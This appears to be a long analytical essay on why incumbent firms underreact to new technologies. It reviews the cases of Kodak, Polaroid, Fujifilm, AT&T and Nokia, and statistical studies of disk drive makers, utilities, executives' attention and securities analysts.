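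Kodak's consumer digital cameras finally made a profit in the second half of 2003, and Kodak led the US market for digital cameras in 2004 and 2005. The profits were too small to replace those from film. Antonio Perez, who became chief executive in 2005, bet on home inkjet printers, which Kodak launched in 2007. Apple launched the iPhone the same year, and smartphones soon reduced the need for separate cameras and printed photographs. Kodak, which was also paying to close its film factories, ran short of cash and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

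### Why Kodak failed anyway

Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute the failure to three conditions:

- **High aspirations.** Kodak's managers compared every new business with film, which was unusually profitable.
- **Uncertainty.** Managers did not know when customers would adopt digital photography, what they would use it for or which kinds of business would make money from it.
- **Film's apparent strength.** Film sales kept growing through the years in which Kodak pushed hardest into digital, so the old technology appeared safe while the new one was losing money.

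High aspirations are the least convincing of these explanations. A new business is worth keeping if it earns more than the money would earn elsewhere, even if it earns less than film. But Kodak's digital business lost money until 2003 and its copiers barely broke even over decades, so both would have failed that test too. Sterling made money, but Kodak sold it mainly because film was its only large business that produced enough cash to invest.

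Uncertainty about timing explains much more. Kodak lost heavily on digital cameras for years, and Wall Street analysts complained about the losses. A firm that had the same forecast but started later might have lost less.

Vinokurova and Kapoor also conclude that organizational inertia played only a limited part. Much of their evidence is that Kodak spent money and launched products, but a firm can do both while steering a new technology away from its best customers. Kodak seems to have done some of this. In 1987 it launched a set of electronic photography equipment that did not include a camera, although it had developed one. Its Photo CD, introduced in 1992, stored digital copies of pictures taken on film, so customers still had to buy film. Another draft of the 2022 paper explicitly states that managers tried to postpone the change in their most profitable markets, amateur photography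 and motion pictures.

The replacement effect predicts this pattern, because an incumbent has the most to lose where the new product would displace its own sales. Price could also explain it. Sony's electronic camera cost $4,000 when it reached the United States in 1987, while 80% of the film cameras in use at the start of that decade had cost under $50. Laboratories and newspapers would therefore have been the first buyers regardless of how Kodak's managers felt about film. The record does not show which reason mattered more.

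Moon instead criticizes Kodak for not trying to create a consumer market for digital photography as it had once done for snapshots. The Photo CD partly supports this. It would have suited estate agents and professional photographers, but Kodak aimed it at families, partly because its consumer division had the most money to spend on marketing. But advertising could not have fixed the batteries or given every household a suitable computer.

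It is also unclear whether a better effort would have saved Kodak. By the end of 1998, more than 70 firms had entered the digital camera market, with over 250 models. Competition held prices down, and Kodak earned little even as the market leader. Vinokurova and Kapoor write that even with hindsight it is not clear whether, or how, the company could have survived.

Kodak is therefore a poor example of denial, because it mainly acted on the threat and failed. Willy Shih, who ran its consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, writes in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people often wrongly describe Kodak's managers as having recognized the threat too late. The company's clearest hesitation was in copiers. Kodak was used to selling cheap products through dealers, and its managers were reluctant to lease expensive machines directly to offices or to build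 the large sales force this required.

### Polaroid and the belief in consumables

Polaroid made instant cameras and sold them at or below cost to earn money on the film. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied Polaroid's response to digital photography because they thought earlier research had paid too little attention to what managers believe. Giovanni Gavetti retells the case in *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, from the Tuck School of Business.

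Polaroid's managers firmly believed that new technology creates new markets, so they funded digital research from the early 1980s. They were also convinced that all the money in photography came from consumables such as film, paper and chemicals. The digital team first tried to build a camera that could print pictures on the spot, but the technology was not ready. The team then turned to an ordinary digital camera, and by 1993 it had a working prototype of a consumer model with a resolution of over a million pixels, arguably the first of its kind, according to Gavetti.

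Polaroid's senior managers gave its digital camera little backing because it used no film. The team had to work on a digital X-ray machine instead, which flopped, and the camera went on sale only in 1996, as the PDC-2000. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Gavetti calls the problem *cognitive inertia*: the company learned the new skills it needed, but its managers kept their old picture of how the business worked.

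The managers had a point, however. In 1997 Polaroid's chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, predicted that digital cameras would sell in large numbers at low profit, and that without something to sell alongside them "the business model falls apart". Kodak's experience showed that he was largely right about cameras. Polaroid probably would not have prospered by selling them, even with a head start.

DiCamillo also expected people to keep wanting printed pictures, and said that Polaroid would be in deep trouble if they did not. This was the more damaging belief, because it left the company dependent on print sales. Polaroid's managers foresaw the change but acted late, about three years after they had a working camera. By the definition used earlier, the delay was an underreaction only if selling the camera sooner would have been worthwhile, which is doubtful.

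### What Fujifilm did differently

Fujifilm, Kodak's smaller Japanese rival, lost its film market at the same time but survived. The usual explanation is that it diversified. It moved into cosmetics and pharmaceuticals, sold specialized films for flat-screen displays, and in 2001 took majority control of Fuji Xerox, its office copier joint venture.

Diversification and research spending alone cannot explain why Fujifilm fared better than Kodak. Kodak also went into copiers and pharmaceuticals, and it spent a similar share of its sales on research. The difference is that Kodak had sold or spun off most of its other large businesses by 1996, before its film sales began to fall in 2001, while Fujifilm still had other large sources of income when film collapsed.

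Diversification therefore seems to largely explain Fujifilm's survival, but having the right businesses at the right time seems to have mattered more than the decision to diversify. Kodak gave up its other businesses for reasons that made sense in the mid-1990s, when it had heavy debts and film made most of its money. Eastman Chemical, which Kodak spun off in 1993, was still in business after Kodak went bankrupt. If Kodak had kept it, people might now cite it as evidence of Kodak's foresight.

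Fujifilm was not preparing to leave film either. According to Forrester's *How (Not) To Evolve Your Business Model*, the company tripled its share of the US film market to 20% between 1980 and 2000 by cutting prices, sponsoring the Los Angeles Olympics and building a US factory. Much of the popular account of its transformation comes from Shigetaka Komori, its chief executive at the time, who wrote a book about it. Because the two companies also differed in size, debt and national business culture, comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered.

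### AT&T and packet switching

*Packet switching* divides a message into small blocks that can travel by different routes and rejoin at the other end. The telephone network used *circuit switching*, which keeps a line open for the whole call. In the early 1960s Paul Baran was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. There he proposed a packet network that could survive a nuclear attack.

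Baran spent years trying to interest AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, in the idea. He recalled in later interviews that its engineers told him it would not work, and that one said AT&T would not help create its own competitor. In the early 1970s AT&T also declined to take over the Arpanet, the government's packet network, which later grew into the internet.

AT&T's response combined a belief that the technology could not work with a refusal to create a competitor. Only the belief is a failure of foresight, since someone who refuses to create a competitor has foreseen the change, at least as a possibility, and decided not to act. Baran's recollections do not show which attitude determined the decision.

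The refusal probably cost AT&T little for a long time. Few customers needed to send data, and a 1956 settlement with the government limited AT&T largely to its regulated telephone business. AT&T's 1984 breakup followed an antitrust suit and had nothing to do with packet networks. AT&T failed to see where communications technology was going, but it is harder to show that the refusal was a bad business decision for the managers who made it. Most of the evidence also comes from Baran and other internet pioneers, who turned out to be right and had reason to emphasize the opposition they faced.

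### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

In another well-known story, AT&T asked the consulting firm McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones would be in use by 2000. McKinsey forecast about 900,000, so AT&T stayed out of the market. The United States alone had about 109 million mobile subscribers at the end of 2000, more than a hundred times the forecast.

Retellings usually trace back to an October 1999 article in *The Economist*, published nearly twenty years after the event. The figure there was worldwide, but many later versions apply it to the United States. According to the article, McKinsey's reasons were that the phones were heavy, the batteries ran down quickly, coverage was patchy and calls were very expensive. Without the original study, nobody can check what question AT&T asked or how confident the consultants were.

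If the story is accurate, AT&T paid for a bad forecast and followed it, rather than ignoring a warning. The mistake was to judge the technology by its performance at the time, even though falling electronics costs were likely to fix several of the faults on the list. Better forecasting would have helped, but urging AT&T's managers to act more boldly on the forecast they had would not.

The forecast was only one reason AT&T lacked a mobile business. In the 1984 breakup, the local telephone companies became independent and took the mobile licenses with them. AT&T later changed its mind and in 1994 bought McCaw Cellular, then the largest US mobile operator, for more than $11 billion.

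### Fear inside Nokia

Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones when Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and by 2014 it had sold its phone business to Microsoft. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy studied this decline in a 2016 paper in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, based on 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and with outside experts.

They found that top managers, who feared competitors and shareholders, pressed for new phones quickly without fully explaining how serious the threat was. Middle managers were more afraid of their superiors and of losing status to colleagues. When they could not meet a target, many kept quiet or gave an optimistic report. Top managers therefore believed that Nokia's software was in better shape than it was. They kept putting resources into the next phones and too little into a new operating system, which would take years to build.

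This mechanism resembles the theory that threats make organizations rigid, because outside pressure limited what top managers could learn. They had enough warnings about Apple but lacked information about their own organization, and pushing harder for results made that lack worse. Leaders who try to create urgency may also learn less about their own organizations if staff think that reporting bad news will harm their careers.

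The study's main weakness is that people described their fears only after Nokia had lost. An engineer who says the bosses would not listen and a boss who says nobody told the truth each have reason to prefer their own account. Nokia also had problems that had little to do with fear, such as an aging operating system and a rival that had attracted many app developers. The study makes a good case that reporting was distorted, but it cannot show that honest reporting would have saved Nokia's phones.

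On this evidence, Nokia foresaw the threat and responded, but with wrong information about its own abilities. Its managers also put off the work that would take longest, so part of the failure was underreaction.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | What the organization foresaw | What it did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak and digital photography | The change and its rough date | Spent heavily for decades on digital products and other businesses | Acted without success, with some delay in its most profitable markets |
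| Polaroid and digital photography | Digital cameras, and their low profits | Developed a camera early but sold it late | Foresaw but acted late, though acting sooner may not have paid |
| Fujifilm and digital photography | The decline of film | Kept and expanded its other businesses | None, since it survived |
| AT&T and packet switching | Little, though at least one engineer saw a possible competitor | Refused to help build it | Mostly failed to foresee |
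| AT&T and mobile phones | Far too small a market, if the story is accurate | Stayed out, then bought its way in | Failed to foresee |
| Nokia and smartphones | The threat, but not its own weakness | Rushed out phones and neglected the operating system | Acted without success, and partly underreacted |

Contrary to the popular account, none of these firms foresaw the change and did nothing about it. Polaroid came closest, and its managers had a reasonable argument for holding back.

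### Choosing cases by how they end

Almost all of these cases are well known because the organization lost, and studying only failures cannot show whether denial made a difference. Suppose 100 leading firms hear that a new technology will overtake them, and 80 of them play the warning down. Ten of the firms later collapse, including 8 that played it down. A history of those ten would show denial in most cases. But 72 of the 90 surviving firms also played the warning down. This is the same 80%, so in this example denial made no difference to whether a firm survived.

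Researchers also tend to study the most dramatic failures. Vinokurova and Kapoor count more than 80 articles and books on Nokia's struggle with smartphones, so a reader can find support in them for almost any theory of why firms fail.

Kodak's 1978 forecast stands out today because it came true, but Kodak's managers had many forecasts, and several were badly wrong. A 1958 forecast put the eventual number of office copiers worldwide at a million and did not anticipate the plain-paper machine that Xerox launched a year later. Part of Kodak's interest in biotechnology came from a consultant's forecast of a $23 billion market by 2000. Fisher's forecast that digital would break even in 1997 was also wrong. A manager deciding how much to spend in 1985 had to choose among forecasts like these without knowing which were right.

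Vinokurova and Kapoor knew that interviewees might misremember, so they checked the interviews against documents from the time, and some interviewees gave them notes they had made in those years. This is a good safeguard, but it cannot correct for the choice of interviewees, since people who stay at a company for 24 years may judge it kindly. Company documents have their own slant, as annual reports are written for shareholders and describe new products but rarely the internal arguments that delayed them.

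Tripsas and Gavetti published their study of Polaroid in 2000, before the company went bankrupt, so it is less subject to hindsight than most case studies. But Polaroid was already struggling, and they had chosen it as an example of an established firm that found it hard to adapt.

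## Statistical evidence from the disk drive industry

Few firms that misjudge a new technology become famous enough for anyone to write their history, but a trade publication recorded almost every hard disk drive manufacturer each year, including those that failed quickly. The technology also changed often enough for researchers to watch established firms respond several times within twenty years. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) recalls a friend pointing out that geneticists study fruit flies instead of humans because fruit flies are born and die within a day. Disk drive makers were the closest equivalent he could find in business.

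### Knowing which drive came next

The industry classes hard disk drives by the diameter of the magnetic disks that store the data. Mainframe computers used 14-inch drives, minicomputers used 8-inch drives, desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s, and notebooks used 2.5-inch drives. A firm moving to a smaller size could still use its knowledge of disk drives, but it had to find a workable arrangement of the parts by trial and error, build new assembly lines and learn to produce reliably in volume.

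The trade publication was the *Disk/Trend Reports*, which James Porter edited in Silicon Valley. It gave yearly prices and sales for each size of drive and about half a page on each manufacturer. From the volumes for 1977 to 1999, Igami compiled 1,378 yearly records on 178 firms.

These firms knew which size was coming. Igami reports that engineers and managers throughout the industry shared a technical roadmap. When the Scottish firm Rodime obtained a patent on the concept of a 3.5-inch drive in 1986, others in the industry were outraged because they had considered the size part of their common standards. A firm that was late with 3.5-inch drives had therefore almost certainly foreseen them. It was harder to forecast who would buy the smaller drives, and how soon.

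### Leading firms and their customers

Christensen (1993), in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, used the trade reports to trace which firms led each technical change. Established firms usually led when the change made drives better for their existing customers. They were first with expensive new components such as thin-film recording heads, which took years to develop. They usually fell behind when the change was to a smaller disk.

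Newcomers began selling the first 8-inch drives around 1978. These held 10 to 40 megabytes, while mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400. Minicomputer makers bought them because they needed smaller drives. The capacity of 8-inch drives then grew faster than mainframe buyers' needs, until the newcomers could take the mainframe market too. Most of the large integrated firms that had founded the industry eventually left it.

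Christensen's explanation is that established firms budget for what their current customers want. His best-known example is Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives. Its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes in 1985, but its customers, including IBM's desktop computer business, wanted more storage than the small drives offered. Managers shelved the project, and Seagate did not sell a 3.5-inch drive until 1988. By then Conner Peripherals, which former employees of Seagate and another drive maker had helped start, was selling large numbers of 3.5-inch drives to Compaq for portable computers.

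The move to 2.5-inch drives is a rough test of this explanation. The buyers were portable computer makers, which already bought 3.5-inch drives from the established firms, and this time those firms quickly dominated the market. This suggests that shrinking the disk was not what defeated incumbents in the earlier transitions. The evidence is limited, however, because there were only a handful of size changes and Christensen developed his explanation from the same industry he used to illustrate it.

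### Experience as an advantage

If current customers hold firms back, the firms that have sold most to them should be the least likely to enter the next market. King and Tucci (2002), in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, tested this on 174 organizations, nearly every producer in the world, from 1976 to 1995. For each firm that already sold drives, they estimated the chance that it would start making the next drive size the following year. They measured experience as the number of drives the firm had sold in existing markets, with older sales weighted less. They controlled for market share, the parent company's revenue, nationality and how advanced the firm's drives were.

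King and Tucci found that each additional standard deviation of experience raised a firm's odds of entering the next market by about 86%, the opposite of what the customer explanation implies. Having entered a new market before did not make another entry more likely, and may have made it less likely. They suspect that some weak firms had struggled through one change and could not manage another.

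They then estimated how entering affected sales. The average firm that entered the 5.25-inch market went on to sell about 87,000 drives, compared with an estimated 6,000 if it had stayed out. The average firm that stayed out sold about 3,000, compared with an estimated 18,000 if it had entered. These figures leave out the cost of entering, and if every firm had entered, each would have sold less, so King and Tucci don't conclude that staying out was a mistake. But if it was a mistake for some firms, they were mostly the less experienced ones, which might not have understood the opportunity.

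Eight of the ten largest producers in 1995 had started out making an earlier size of drive, five of them 14-inch drives. The popular view that each generation wipes out the last is therefore too simple, even for the industry that inspired it.

### How the two studies can both be right

Christensen compared incumbents with newcomers, while King and Tucci compared incumbents with each other. Suppose newcomers start making a new drive in its first year, experienced incumbents in the third and inexperienced incumbents in the fifth. Incumbents would then be later than newcomers, as Christensen found, and experienced incumbents would be earlier than inexperienced ones, as King and Tucci found.

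The studies also looked at different firms. Christensen and Bower mainly wanted to know why the top firms lost their positions, and found that inertia had delayed new drives at a handful of them. King and Tucci's result describes the typical incumbent, and they point out that experience could help most firms while making the largest ones rigid. They found no significant evidence that the top five firms in each generation were slower or less likely to enter, but there were too few such firms for a firm conclusion.

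Entering a market is also easier than leading it. King and Tucci counted any entry made before sales of the new size peaked, so a firm that arrived several years late with a mediocre drive counted as having responded.

Some of the advantage they attribute to experience may be general competence, because a well-run firm will both sell more drives and enter more markets. The result held when they compared each firm only with itself over time, although this method has to drop every firm that never entered.

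King and Tucci provide strong evidence against the general claim that serving existing customers makes firms rigid, but weaker evidence against the claim that it made the leaders late. Neither study measures how much an incumbent stood to lose by moving early.

### Half of them never adopted

Igami found that across four changes of disk size, only about half of incumbents ever made the next generation of drive. Those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. King and Tucci's data on three of these changes show the same proportion, with incumbents entering in 87 of the 174 cases where they faced a new size.

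The comparison somewhat overstates how well newcomers did relative to incumbents. It includes every incumbent, even those that did not want to make the new drive, but only the newcomers that made one. It leaves out the would-be newcomers in the trade reports that announced a drive but never shipped it.

Even so, a two-year delay needs explaining, and Igami set out to measure three factors that could affect it. The replacement effect should slow incumbents down because new drives take sales from their old ones, while the incentive to preempt rivals should speed them up. The cost of switching could do either, since incumbents may have useful skills or rigid habits.

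Nobody can observe these motives directly, and no natural experiment changed one while leaving the others alone. Igami therefore used *structural estimation*, which means modeling the choices that firms faced, finding the values of the model's unknown quantities that best reproduce what the firms did, and then removing one motive to see what changes. Igami focused on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes competed for the same desktop computers.

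### Building the model

Igami first estimates how readily buyers would switch from an old drive to a new one, since this determines how much of its own business an incumbent would lose. His equation relates each product's sales, compared with sales of other storage devices, to its price, capacity and size.

A simple version of this calculation understates how much buyers care about price, because some drives are popular for reasons missing from the data and these drives tend to be expensive. Igami corrected for this by using only the price variation predicted by factors that have little to do with a drive's popularity, such as the price of the same kind of drive in another region. This more than tripled the estimated effect of price. A $100 price increase cut a drive's sales relative to other storage devices by about 28%. At the same price and capacity, a 3.5-inch drive sold about two and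 a half times as many units as a 5.25-inch one.

Igami next worked out what the drives cost to make, which firms do not publish. Igami assumed that each firm chose its most profitable output, given what its rivals produced. Once the buyers' behavior is known, only one production cost makes the observed output the best choice. A firm that makes both sizes considers that each extra 3.5-inch drive lowers the price it gets for its 5.25-inch drives, which is how the replacement effect enters the model. Igami could then calculate the yearly profit of every type of firm for any number of competitors.

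Finally, the model treats the eighteen years as a game. Each year, an incumbent making only old drives has three options:

- It can leave the industry and recover some money by selling its assets.
- It can carry on with old drives and decide again next year.
- It can pay a one-time cost and make both sizes from next year.

A potential newcomer either pays to enter or gives up. Each firm weighs its future profits, which depend on its rivals' choices, and discounts them by 12% a year. Each firm also has private reasons that make an option slightly cheaper or more expensive than it looks from outside. Igami assumed that the industry stopped changing in 1998 and worked out the firms' best choices for that year, then for each earlier year in turn. He repeated this with different adoption costs until the predicted choices were as close as possible to the real ones.

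In the 2013 draft, the best-fit estimate of the cost of adopting 3.5-inch drives was 1.99 for an incumbent and 4.60 for a newcomer, in the model's units. Incumbents were late to switch even though their estimated cost was less than half that of newcomers.

The model also suggests why some incumbents never switched. Their yearly chance of adopting rose to 37% in 1988, as demand took off, and then dropped to about 1%. By then a dozen firms were already making the new drives, and becoming the thirteenth would not have been profitable. An incumbent that stayed out in 1993 may have chosen sensibly, even if it should have switched in 1987.

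### Switching off one motive at a time

Igami measured the gap between the two groups as the difference in the share that had adopted by each year, averaged over the first half of the period. He then reran the model with one motive changed.

| Version of the model | Average gap between newcomers and incumbents (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.32 |
| Incumbents ignore the effect on their old drives | 5.27 |
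| Firms ignore their influence on rivals | 16.45 |
| Incumbents and newcomers pay the same adoption cost | 51.73 |

To remove the replacement effect, Igami split each incumbent into two separate firms, one that kept making old drives and one that could make new drives without considering the damage to the first. The gap roughly halved. The 2013 draft attributes 51% of the delay to the replacement effect, although the figures in its table give 49%. The published 2017 version raised the estimate to at least 57%.

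Preemption also had a strong effect. The gap would have been 59% wider if firms had not tried to discourage their rivals. Incumbents also depended heavily on their cost advantage. When both groups paid 3.30, no more than two incumbents were making the new drives at any time.

There is independent evidence that disk drive makers cared about competing with their own products. Ruebeck (2005), in *Model exit in a vertically differentiated market*, studied why they withdrew particular models and found that competition from a firm's own products had a more robust effect than competition from other firms' products.

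Much of what looks like organizational inertia may therefore be a rational response to incentives. Splitting a firm in two would make the new half move faster, but it might not benefit the owners. Suppose a new division would cost 4 to start, earn 8, and reduce the old division's sales by 7. The new division would gain 4, but the firm as a whole would lose 3. An incumbent that holds back for this reason is not underreacting by the definition used earlier, because acting sooner would not have been worthwhile for it.

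Society did not obviously lose much from the delay either. Igami also simulated a rule, announced in advance, that only firms adopting in 1981 could ever make 3.5-inch drives. In the simulation, seven of the eleven incumbents adopted immediately. But total benefits to society between 1981 and 1998 rose by only 0.5%, because weaker competition mostly offset the savings from having fewer firms pay to switch. The simulation cannot show that seven real firms would have managed to switch in a year, since the model assumes that any firm willing to pay can do so.

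### What the model takes for granted

The firms in Igami's model have *rational expectations*, meaning that each correctly predicts how its rivals tend to behave. They also know in advance how demand and production costs will change until 1998. Because these firms cannot misjudge the market, the model cannot show how many real firms did.

Igami defends this by arguing that incumbents and newcomers hold the same beliefs, so beliefs are unlikely to explain the difference between them. But Christensen's argument is largely that they saw different markets. Seagate's managers asked desktop computer makers about 3.5-inch drives and were discouraged, while Conner's founders were talking to Compaq. If an incumbent stayed out because it underestimated demand, the model would have to attribute its absence to something else, most likely a higher cost of adopting.

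The estimated cost advantage is also less conclusive than it looks. It is a net figure, so an incumbent could be held back by rigid routines and still have lower costs because it already had factories and customers. A newcomer's estimated cost of 4.60 includes the cost of entering the industry, and a newcomer that quits recovers 4.00. Igami suggests that the remaining 0.60 may be the cost of the innovation itself. On that reading, newcomers could innovate at lower cost than incumbents, whose cost was 1.99, roughly as the theory of inertia predicts. The method also could not produce usable standard errors for these costs, so their precision is unclear.

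The estimated size of the replacement effect depends partly on the demand equation, which assumes that a new drive takes sales from other products in proportion to their market shares. If 3.5-inch drives appealed to different buyers, the model overstates what incumbents had to lose.

In Christensen's account of Seagate, the early buyers of 3.5-inch drives were makers of portable computers, who had little use for 5.25-inch drives, so selling to them would have displaced few of Seagate's existing sales. By 1988 the small drives were good enough for desktops, and Seagate sold them mainly to its existing customers, in place of its own older drives. If he is right, some of the replacement effect that Igami measured was a result of waiting as well as a reason for it.

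## Statistical evidence on managers, investors and other industries

Igami's model of the disk drive industry assumed that every firm judged its market correctly, so it could not show how much managers' beliefs mattered. Other researchers have tried to measure those beliefs from what managers told shareholders as a new technology spread and what stock market analysts wrote about the same companies.

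### What chief executives wrote to shareholders

When fiber optics, which carries signals as light through glass, created a new product market, communications technology firms had to decide whether and when to enter it. *Cognition and Renewal* (Eggers and Kaplan, 2009) studied why some entered sooner than others.

They used a *hazard-rate model*, which estimates the chance that an event happens to a firm in a given year if it has not happened to that firm before. For example, if 5 of 50 firms without a fiber-optic product launch one this year, the hazard rate is 10%. If 9 of the remaining 45 launch one next year, the rate is 20%. The model estimates how much each characteristic of a firm raises or lowers the rate. It uses every year in which a firm stayed out, so it can include firms that never entered, which a simple comparison of entry dates would have to leave out.

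Eggers and Kaplan measured chief executives' attention indirectly, by counting relevant words in their annual letters to shareholders. Firms entered the new market faster when their chief executives paid attention to the emerging technology and the industry it affected, and more slowly when the executives focused on existing technologies. This is better evidence for Ocasio's theory of limited attention than any single case, because the researchers measured attention separately from action.

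*Cognition, capabilities, and incentives* (Kaplan, 2008) compared this explanation with its main rivals, using data on 71 communications firms over time. The chief executive's thinking, the firm's capabilities and its incentives each separately affected how much the firm invested in optical technology. Firms changed most when all three favored the new technology. A chief executive's conviction could partly make up for weak capabilities or incentives, which none of the economic theories would predict.

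The main doubt about both studies is whether managers' attention to a technology leads the firm to act or the reverse. A letter to shareholders may mention fiber optics because the firm started developing a product two years earlier, so the letter would predict entry without causing it. Senior managers can also be the last to change their minds. *Managing the Future* (Yadav, Prabhu and Chandy) quotes a manager who recalled that beliefs shaped by earlier successes had kept management from responding, while production planners and financial analysts simply worked with the numbers. The senior managers changed course only after "the sight of unrelenting red ink."

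Managers who pay close attention to a technology may still disagree about it. Kaplan also studied one communications company, given the pseudonym CommCorp, from the inside. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes how a senior scientist there proposed responding to the optical market crash by investing aggressively in consumer fiber networks. Colleagues argued over the future value of fiber optics and the likely demand. A word count would have shown that the company was paying plenty of attention to fiber optics, but not which side was winning the argument.

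### Attention without action at electric utilities

Rooftop solar panels present US electric utilities with a similar choice. Utilities make their money from large power plants and the lines that deliver electricity, and households with panels buy less of it. Eklund, Raj and Eggers (2025) argue in *Attention Focus and New Opportunities* that attention to such a change is not enough to produce action. Managers who attended to the change were less likely to act on it if they also attended to a competing issue or spread their attention over many issues, especially at smaller firms.

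*Looking out of the window & into the mirror* (2022), an earlier version of the work, describes the measurements. Eklund and colleagues collected 2,692 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives brief investors each quarter, from 70 listed utilities between 2003 and 2019. Software counted words about local generation such as rooftop solar, central power plants and internal reorganization. It covered only the executives' prepared remarks, since analysts choose the questions that follow. The researchers' main measure of adaptation was the share of household customers with a net meter, which credits a household for the power it sends to the grid.

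On average, talk about local generation had a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with net metering a year later (p = 0.17), but the relationship varied widely between utilities. Where executives said little about central power plants, one standard deviation more talk about local generation went with 0.37 standard deviations more net metering. Where they said a lot about central plants, it went with 0.07 standard deviations less. The relationship was also weaker at utilities with many subsidiaries than at those with few (0.04 against 0.24), and stronger where executives talked more about internal reorganization (0.26 against 0.07).

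This fits the theories of limited attention and organizational inertia, but the measure of adaptation is questionable. Households decide whether to buy solar panels, so executives may start talking about solar because their customers are already installing it. Executives who talk about solar also don't necessarily welcome it. The working paper quotes, for example, Pinnacle West, a utility that told investors in 2014 that raising "the net metering problem" early had made it stronger. Because the measure counts words, it cannot distinguish utilities that are preparing for solar power from those preparing to fight it.

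It is also hard to say that the slower utilities underreacted. Only 1.3% of US residential customers had solar panels in 2018, so an executive could reasonably have thought the change was distant. But the number of customers with local generation had been growing by 39% a year. At that rate, the share would have reached 14%, Australia's level in 2020, in a little over seven years, a small part of a power plant's working life.

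### What analysts left out

Managers of listed companies also have to answer to investors. Securities analysts, who work for banks and brokers, publish reports on these companies and recommend whether to buy their shares.

*Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities* (Benner, 2008) examines photography and wireline telephony. In both industries, analysts' reports largely did not mention the new digital technology for several years, and it had little apparent effect on recommendations or share prices. Analysts and investors kept rewarding companies for the cash from their old business, even as it became more certain that the old technology would become obsolete.

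Benner's *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (2010) looks at which products analysts noticed, using 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid from 1990 to 2001 and 420 reports on four regional telephone companies from 2002 to 2005. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, gives some of the counts in its summary, *Securities Analysts' Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010). Between 1990 and 1996, the analysts mentioned Kodak's new film format with digital features 144 times and its Photo CD 38 times, but never mentioned its digital camera, the DCS 100. A search of newspapers and magazines for the same years found 493 articles about Kodak's digital products, so the analysts could easily have known about them.

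The pattern in telephony was similar. Analysts ignored the companies' new internet calling services despite hundreds of press articles about them, but the analysts' reports mentioned the companies' applications for permission to sell long-distance service over their existing lines nearly 800 times.

The DCS 100 is not the strongest example, because such an expensive camera could hardly have affected the profits of a company as large as Kodak. The analysts were right to doubt that digital cameras would make money soon. But Benner found that the film-based products they liked generally did badly too, so good judgment about profits doesn't fully explain their preference.

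The title of the publisher's summary overstates the article's evidence, which shows how analysts reacted to companies but not whether companies changed course as a result. *Offsetting Illegitimacy* (Benner and Ranganathan, 2011) tested whether they did, using photography, telephone and newspaper companies, with food companies for comparison. A worse average analyst rating led to lower capital spending in the following year, and the effect was stronger in the three industries facing a technological change than elsewhere.

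Some companies kept investing anyway. Verizon's chief executive, Ivan Seidenberg, told analysts in 2004, "I think our Company cannot be afraid of you". Companies with high spending and poor ratings were more likely to announce share buybacks, which usually raise the share price. In effect, they used some of their cash to placate shareholders and the rest to adapt.

Benner and Ranganathan controlled for revenue, earnings, debt, cash and the previous year's spending, which makes their result more credible than a simple correlation. Analysts may still have lowered a rating because they expected trouble at the company, and the trouble itself would then have reduced spending. Capital spending also includes money for the old technology, so a company that cut it did not necessarily neglect the new one.

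Later research is divided on whether analysts discourage innovation. Benner and Beunza (2023), in *The Influence of Analysts on Innovation*, suggest that the answer depends on the company's age. When Amazon was new, some analysts compared it with the bookseller Barnes & Noble and others with the computer maker Dell. Because no existing comparison explained its share price, they eventually created a new category for internet companies. An established company already has a category, and analysts keep judging it by that category's measures. This is only a theory so far, and it applies only to listed companies, but unlike the option value of waiting, it gives a reason for incumbents to be slower than newcomers.

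### How many radical innovations come from incumbents

Studies of slow incumbents cannot show how common such firms are. One way to find out is to list important innovations and check who introduced them. In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) did this for radical innovations in consumer durables and office products (93 in the working-paper version). The "curse" is the common belief that large, established firms rarely introduce radical innovations.

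Chandy and Tellis found at best partial support for this belief. Newcomers and small firms had introduced slightly more of the innovations over the whole period, but large incumbents introduced most of those that appeared after the Second World War. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation* reports a similar result from more recent research by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul, in which incumbents were more likely than smaller firms to pursue technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed.

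These results show who innovates, not how most incumbents respond. Suppose an industry has 20 established firms, and one introduces a radical new product while the other 19 ignore it. A list of innovations would credit this one to an incumbent, although 95% of the incumbents did nothing. Chandy and Tellis therefore disprove the claim that established firms cannot produce radical innovations, but their evidence is compatible with widespread underreaction.

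### Testing disruption theory on its own examples

Christensen's explanation of why leading firms fail became known as disruption theory. He and Michael Raynor illustrated it with 77 cases in two books. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh (2015) checked whether those cases fit the theory. King and Christopher Tucci had earlier written the study of experience among disk drive makers.

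King and Baatartogtokh identified four conditions in disruption theory and questioned specialists on each industry, 79 in total according to Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*. They did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation. When experts on the same case disagreed, the researchers chose the answer that favored the theory.

| Condition | Cases that met it, out of 77 | A case that did not |
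|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | Local butchers, whose tools had not changed for decades when large meatpackers replaced them |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | Hand-drawn animation, which lost to computers because it cost too much |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | US law schools, because accreditation rules limited online teaching |
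| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 | Department stores, which coexisted with catalog sales |

Only seven cases, or 9%, met all four conditions, including the challenges from Salesforce, Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks. This low figure depends heavily on the second condition. Only 17 cases met it, so no more than 22% could have met all four, whatever the experts said about the other three.

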